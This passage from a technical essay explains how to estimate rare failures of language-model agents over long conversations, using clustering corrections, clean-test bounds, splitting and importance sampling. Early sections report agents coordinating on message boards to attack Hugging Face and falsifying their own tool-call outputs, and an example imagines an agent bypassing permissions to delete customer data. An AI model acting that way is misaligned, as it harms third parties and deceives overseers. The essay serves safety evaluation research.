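OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer. This is evidence that risk can rise as runs get longer, and that developers can reduce this increase. OpenAI recommends that tests be as long as real trajectories.

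OpenAI's evidence that the new safeguards work is encouraging but hard to quantify. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, and the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before. The model may not have repeated the misaligned action in every replay, so a replay without an incident doesn't prove that a safeguard prevented one. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't give the number of runs, so it's hard to tell how strong this evidence is.

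### Unknown denominators and selective disclosure

In the Hugging Face incident, the share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined, but OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The attackers were 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000 agents, and 0.8% if there were 90,000. The published report doesn't give the exact number because OpenAI withheld some quantitative details as commercially sensitive.

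The number of known failures depends on how well organisations detect them. After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI's security staff found an earlier message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. If incident counts rise over the next year, part of the increase may come from better detection.

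The measured trend also depends on which incidents are counted. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

OpenAI also decided which part of the incident outsiders would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of their data come from 7 July onwards. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed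 nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

OpenAI selected most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received by searching for agents that had used the main board, so few of the agents in them could serve as a comparison. We can't use the transcripts to measure how much more often agents misbehave after finding a board than agents with similar tasks that never find one.

The transcripts are imperfect too. In at least 96 of them, agents falsified the output of some of their own tool calls. Every case the investigators noticed was a small, obvious test, but they can't rule out subtler ones. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read and summarise the transcripts.

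Some of these problems would be smaller if companies kept systematic records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases routinely. Estimating a failure rate would also require logs of runs in which nothing went wrong.

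Failure rates from these tests shouldn't be applied directly to customers' agents. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its products' instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. That difference is much larger than most estimates of the effect of history, so a comparison between long runs in a laboratory and short runs in a product could reflect the safeguards more than the length of the runs.

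### When users choose the length

Even complete logs of ordinary conversations could be misleading, because people who have long conversations differ from those who have short ones. Suppose that one user in a hundred is in distress and has a 50-turn conversation with a 0.1% risk of failure at every turn. Everyone else has a five-turn conversation with a 0.01% risk at every turn. About 4.9% of the long conversations contain a failure, compared with 0.05% of the short ones, a nearly hundredfold difference even though no conversation becomes riskier as it continues. The long conversations have ten times as many turns, and the users having them face ten times the risk at each turn.

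A developer could check for this by comparing the first five turns of both groups. In the example, the long conversations are already ten times as risky at turn one. If length alone caused the extra risk, the first turns would be equally risky in both groups.

Comparing short and long conversations becomes unreliable if failures affect how long people stay. A user who gets a bad answer at turn two may leave, which makes short conversations look riskier, or may argue with the model for another hour, which makes long ones look riskier. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating new replies to late messages with and without the earlier turns, as in a fair test of multi-turn attacks, because the user's decision to stay is then the same in both conditions.

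## Forecasting rare failures with whole conversations as the unit

The aggregate-risk formula of Jones and colleagues breaks down for the turns of a conversation, but it can still work with whole conversations in place of queries. Let qⱼ be the chance that conversation j contains at least one failure. If the conversations are independent, the chance that at least one of them contains a failure is

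1 − ∏(1 − qⱼ).

For agents, the unit is a trajectory. Rising hazards, self-conditioning and users who reword refused requests no longer invalidate the formula, because they happen within a conversation and its qⱼ already includes their effects.

qⱼ is the share of runs that would contain a failure if conversation j were run many times from the same starting point. The starting point might be a certain user, goal and first message, and both the model and the user could respond differently in each run. If n conversations are drawn independently from one distribution, the chance of at least one failure simplifies to exactly 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the per-conversation failure rate, the average of qⱼ over that distribution. This holds even if some conversations are far riskier than others.

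### What must still hold

The test conversations have to come from the same distribution as deployment conversations, including in length. A test that stops every conversation at turn ten measures only the failure rate of ten-turn conversations. Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data can help match the two distributions, but not if usage changes later.

The conversations also aren't independent if they share memory, or messages like those that linked the agents in the Hugging Face incident, or if an attacker applies lessons from one conversation to the next. Someone who opens a new chat after every refusal and tries a better wording is making dependent attempts, even though each chat starts with an empty history.

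A tester can account for these links by choosing a larger unit, such as everything one user does in a month or an attacker's whole campaign with its query budget. The formula then applies to the larger units, but there are fewer of them to test.

### Where the conversations come from

Replaying logs is an easy way to get realistic messages. The tester sends a recorded user's messages to the new model one at a time, and the new model replies to each. But the recorded user can't react to those replies. Suppose the old model asked a customer for an order number and the customer supplied it. If the new model instead asks what is wrong with the product, it still gets an order number, and the rest of the conversation is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues avoid this mismatch by generating only one new reply, but that doesn't give a per-conversation failure rate.

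A simulated user is a second language model that receives a goal and some facts, plays the customer, and reacts to the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, while keeping the agent fixed. The simulators were more uniform and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong, and these differences could change how often the agent succeeded.

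Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, using τ-bench's retail tasks and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so a single correction factor wouldn't fix the estimates. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

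Some of these errors are hard to notice from the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users follow their instructions. One simulated user gave its phone number before the agent asked for it, which removed a step the task was supposed to test. The most common violation had almost no visible effect on the agent's reward.

The evidence on simulated users is more favourable when the aim is to rank assistants. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), an earlier study called SimulatorArena found that rankings based on simulated users agreed closely with human rankings, though only for maths tutoring and document writing. A ranking can be right even if every failure rate behind it is wrong, so this agreement doesn't help much with forecasting.

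These comparisons all cover ordinary tasks, where success and failure are both common. Simulators may do worse on rare failures, because a uniform, cooperative simulated user is unlikely to argue with the model for an hour or describe a crisis in a confusing way. Running more simulated conversations doesn't correct this, because even with 300,000 of them, a tester would have a precise estimate only of how the model behaves with that simulator.

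Live testers react as people do, but they are expensive and usually know they are in a test. A paid volunteer can play someone in distress without feeling distressed. Testers who try to break the model also learn from one conversation to the next, so all of one tester's conversations may have to count as a single unit. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators for fast, repeatable comparisons and checking claims about real users separately with people. That seems sensible, but it is hard to test with enough people to rule out rare failures. If each of 451 people had one conversation and none contained a failure, the per-conversation failure rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

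### How much information a batch of conversations holds

Suppose a tester has 20 conversations of 50 turns each and wants to estimate the average per-turn failure rate. Because failures cluster, the 1,000 turns carry less information than 1,000 independent ones.

Let m be the number of turns per conversation and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two turns in the same conversation. If each outcome has variance σ², the sum over one conversation has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The first term is the variance under independence, so correlation multiplies the variance by

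1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Statisticians call this the design effect. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.2, it is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 turns provide as much information as 1,000/10.8, or about 93, independent turns. If 5% of the turns failed, an analyst who ignored the clustering would report a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points instead of about 4.4.

Making the conversations longer hardly helps. With 100 turns each, the 20 conversations would be equivalent to about 96 independent turns, and they could not exceed 100 at any length. Splitting 1,000 turns into 100 conversations of ten would be equivalent to about 357 independent turns, but would provide no data on later turns such as turn 40.

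In practice nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect from the data. If sᵢ꜀ is the score of item i in cluster c, s̄ is the average of all n scores, and SE is the ordinary standard error, then

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄)(sⱼ꜀ − s̄)],

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If two turns in a conversation tend to be above or below average together, their products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula assumes that the clusters are independent of each other.

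Miller measured the difference on existing tests using Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, where several questions concern the same passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, where each maths question appears in several languages, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring the DROP ratio gives a design effect of about 9.3. These results show that clustering can greatly increase the standard error, but they don't provide a value of ρ for conversations because the clusters are passages and translations. *evalci* (2026) implements these methods in a Python library.

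For the per-conversation rate, each conversation gives a single yes or no, so the clustering of its turns doesn't matter. But the conversations themselves may be clustered. A tester who runs 30 scenarios ten times each has 300 conversations. If two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, those 300 give only as much information as about 55 independent conversations. Miller shows that repetition has limited value because part of the uncertainty comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and asking the same questions again reduces only the rest. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

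### What a clean test shows

The clustered formula doesn't help when a test finds no failures, because every score equals the average and the standard error is zero. The tester can instead ask how high the failure rate could be before finding none would be surprising.

If a share q of conversations fail, the probability that none of 300 independent conversations fails is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when q is just under 1%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, meaning that a higher rate would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time. For n conversations, the rule of three gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

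A 1% bound on the failure rate gives very little information about a deployment of 100,000 conversations, because it allows up to 1,000 of them to fail. The test would almost certainly miss much lower failure rates, which would still produce failures at that scale.

| True per-conversation failure rate | Chance that 300 test conversations are all clean | Expected failures in 100,000 conversations | Chance of at least one |
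|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 0.1 | 10% |

A tester would need about 300,000 failure-free conversations to bound the expected number of failures in 100,000 conversations at one, and nearly six million to bound the chance of any failure in those 100,000 at 5%.

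Counting turns instead of conversations can make the bound on the failure rate too low, because turns in the same conversation are not independent. If the 300 conversations have 50 turns each, applying the rule of three to all 15,000 turns would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the per-turn failure rate. But if 1% of conversations failed at every turn, the per-turn rate would be 1%, fifty times higher, and the test would still have a 5% chance of finding no failures.

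A test with no failures can't show that failures ever happen, either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that for well-trained models, plain sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of failure. It proposes guiding the model's word choices towards harmful text, which gives a higher bound that is still rigorous. The bound covers only replies to a single prompt.

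### Bounds over a distribution of conversations

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) calculate such bounds for whole conversations. Their main results cover 68 scenarios, each with a harmful goal. Of these, 28 are about chemical and biological weapons and 40 are about cybercrime. For each scenario, they had language models write roughly 100 related but less harmful questions, and linked those with similar meanings. A random walk along the links produces a conversation. In one version, the attacker adapts, tending to move towards the harmful goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

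The adaptive version doesn't violate the assumptions. The attacker follows the same rule in every conversation and starts fresh each time, so the conversations are independent draws even though the turns within them are not. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each scenario and sampling rule, used GPT-4o to judge the replies, and computed 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for any number of failures.

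On cybercrime, when the questions came in random order, some with added jailbreak text, the median interval was 72.1% to 93.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0% to 7.1% for Amazon's Nova Premier. The second interval corresponds to no failures in 50 conversations. (The rule of three would give an upper limit of 6%, but a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.) Even the best result in the study is therefore compatible with a failure rate of one conversation in 15.

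These figures describe conversations that the researchers constructed to reach a harmful goal, with every question equally likely, so we can't infer from them what share of DeepSeek's real conversations fail. The same limit applies to *Lumos* (2025), which certifies three-turn conversations with fixed or adaptive questions. One of its specifications links seven questions in a way that permits only 22 scripts, so even a valid guarantee over that distribution can cover very little.

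Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues also compare their bounds with a single-turn test. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the lower bound for conversations was more than five percentage points above the single-turn rate in 95 of 160 combinations of scenario and sampling rule. They conclude that single-turn tests substantially underestimate risk. But a conversation contains several questions, so it would fail more often than a single question even if earlier turns had no effect on later ones. When they compared the bounds with fixed conversations of five questions, the number of combinations with a gap that large fell to 16.

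Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, instead bound the worst case, whatever the attacker does. They define p as the lowest chance of getting through one more turn safely from any safe state the conversation could be in. The chance of getting through k turns safely is then at least pᵏ. This doesn't require independence, because 1 − p is at least as high as the hazard at any turn. However, the bound is very pessimistic. With p = 0.95, it guarantees a 60% chance of getting through ten turns safely and an 8% chance for fifty.

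Liu and colleagues try to improve on this with an assumption called safety persistence. They assume that at each turn, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. The guarantee over k turns becomes βᵏ, which they say is better when β is larger than p. But under their definitions β can never exceed p, because staying safe while keeping that distance can't be more likely than just staying safe. β could appear larger only if a tester measured p more cautiously than β. The formal guarantee also covers only attackers who change a few characters of a given message, which excludes Crescendo.

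### Breaking a rare failure into stages

When failures are too rare to count, a tester can try to make them more common in a controlled way. In multilevel splitting, the tester writes the probability of a rare failure as a product of larger probabilities. Suppose an agent looks for a way around a permission error in 10% of runs, finds an administrator's password in 10% of those, and uses it to delete a customer's data in 10% of those. The chance of deletion is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

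*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the procedure with fixed stages. The tester starts, say, 1,000 runs and saves a checkpoint of each run that reaches the first stage. If 100 do, the tester starts 1,000 new runs from those checkpoints, counts how many reach the second stage, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares of runs that reached each stage. For an agent, a checkpoint must include the full history and a copy of every file and system the agent could have changed.

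Splitting the run into three stages takes 3,000 partial runs and produces about 100 deletions, while running the agent 3,000 times from the start would produce about three. In the ideal case, the typical error is about 16% of the true value with splitting and 58% without it. The advantage is larger for rarer failures. If a failure requires passing six stages, each with a 10% chance, its probability is one in a million. Splitting could estimate that probability to within about 23% using 6,000 partial runs, while plain sampling would need over 18 million runs for the same accuracy. Real errors will be larger, because runs that restart from the same checkpoint share a history and are not independent.

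Badly chosen stages can ruin the estimate in several ways:

- The failure can bypass a stage. If the agent also deletes the data in 0.5% of runs by mistyping a folder name, with no permission error involved, the staged estimate of 0.1% misses most of the risk.
- A stage can be too hard to reach. If only one run in 1,000 gets there, all later runs descend from that one history. If none does, the estimate is zero.
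- Reaching a stage may say little about what comes next. Suppose 1% of the runs that reach the first stage have noticed a flaw that makes deletion almost certain, and the others are harmless. A sample of 20 checkpoints will contain none of the dangerous ones 82% of the time, so the estimate is usually far too low and occasionally far too high.

Adaptive splitting chooses the thresholds from the data. The program scores every run, discards the lowest, copies the rest and repeats. Parulekar and Liu (2026) used it in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* to estimate how often random inputs make very small language models choose a particular next token, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched through text often found no input that worked and returned an estimate of zero. Searching through the model's internal activations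 reduced that problem but required a statistical model of normal activations, and any error in that statistical model carries over to the estimate. Extending this to conversations would also require a score for how close an unfinished conversation is to failing.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a score is hard to find. An agent either deleted important data or it didn't, and there is no natural measure of progress toward that outcome. The ideal score would be the chance that the run eventually fails, given everything so far. But at the start of the run, that chance is the number the tester wants to estimate. Training a second model to predict it would require examples of failures, which the tester lacks.

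### Making the model worse on purpose

Yang and colleagues instead use importance sampling. They alter the model's weights so that the failure becomes common, then correct for the change. If the original model would produce a run with probability p and the altered one with probability r, each failure counts as p/r of a failure. The average over many runs of the altered model gives an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure probability. With GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the method estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. It was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities below one in ten million, such as the appearance of a certain token, even counting the training of the altered model.

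The prompt was fixed, so there was no user and no sequence of turns. A longer run makes the correction less stable, because p/r is a product over every token. If the altered model is 20% less likely than the original to write each of 50 replies along some route to failure, a run along that route counts as about 70,000 failures. A small sample will usually miss that route, and the estimate will then be too low with no sign of the error. If the same simulated user talks to both models, at least the probabilities of the user's messages cancel out.

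Schwarzer and Niekum also object that splitting and importance sampling work by causing many failures, which can be dangerous during a test if the failures are severe. Tail extrapolation avoids this because it works from near misses. They applied it to whole episodes of a simple grid game, where a small neural network tries to reach a goal without stepping into traps. Each layout's risk score was the reward the network could expect to lose compared with perfect play. They used 96 layouts to forecast the worst score among 1,920. Only about 0.15% of layouts had traps, so the 96 usually contained none. The forecast was too low until they trained the network to make the forecast more accurate, which cut the squared error by a factor of 14.

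No published work seems to extend tail extrapolation to conversations or to runs of language-model agents. The main obstacle is computing the score. Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of a particular harmful reply directly, but a conversation can fail through countless different exchanges. If a conversation start has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to failure, a tester would have to run it 10,000 times to expect one failure. Doing that for 900 starts, with 50 turns per conversation, would take 450 million replies. Schwarzer and Niekum needed only one to sixteen episodes per layout when they estimated the score by sampling, because every episode in their game ends with a graded reward.
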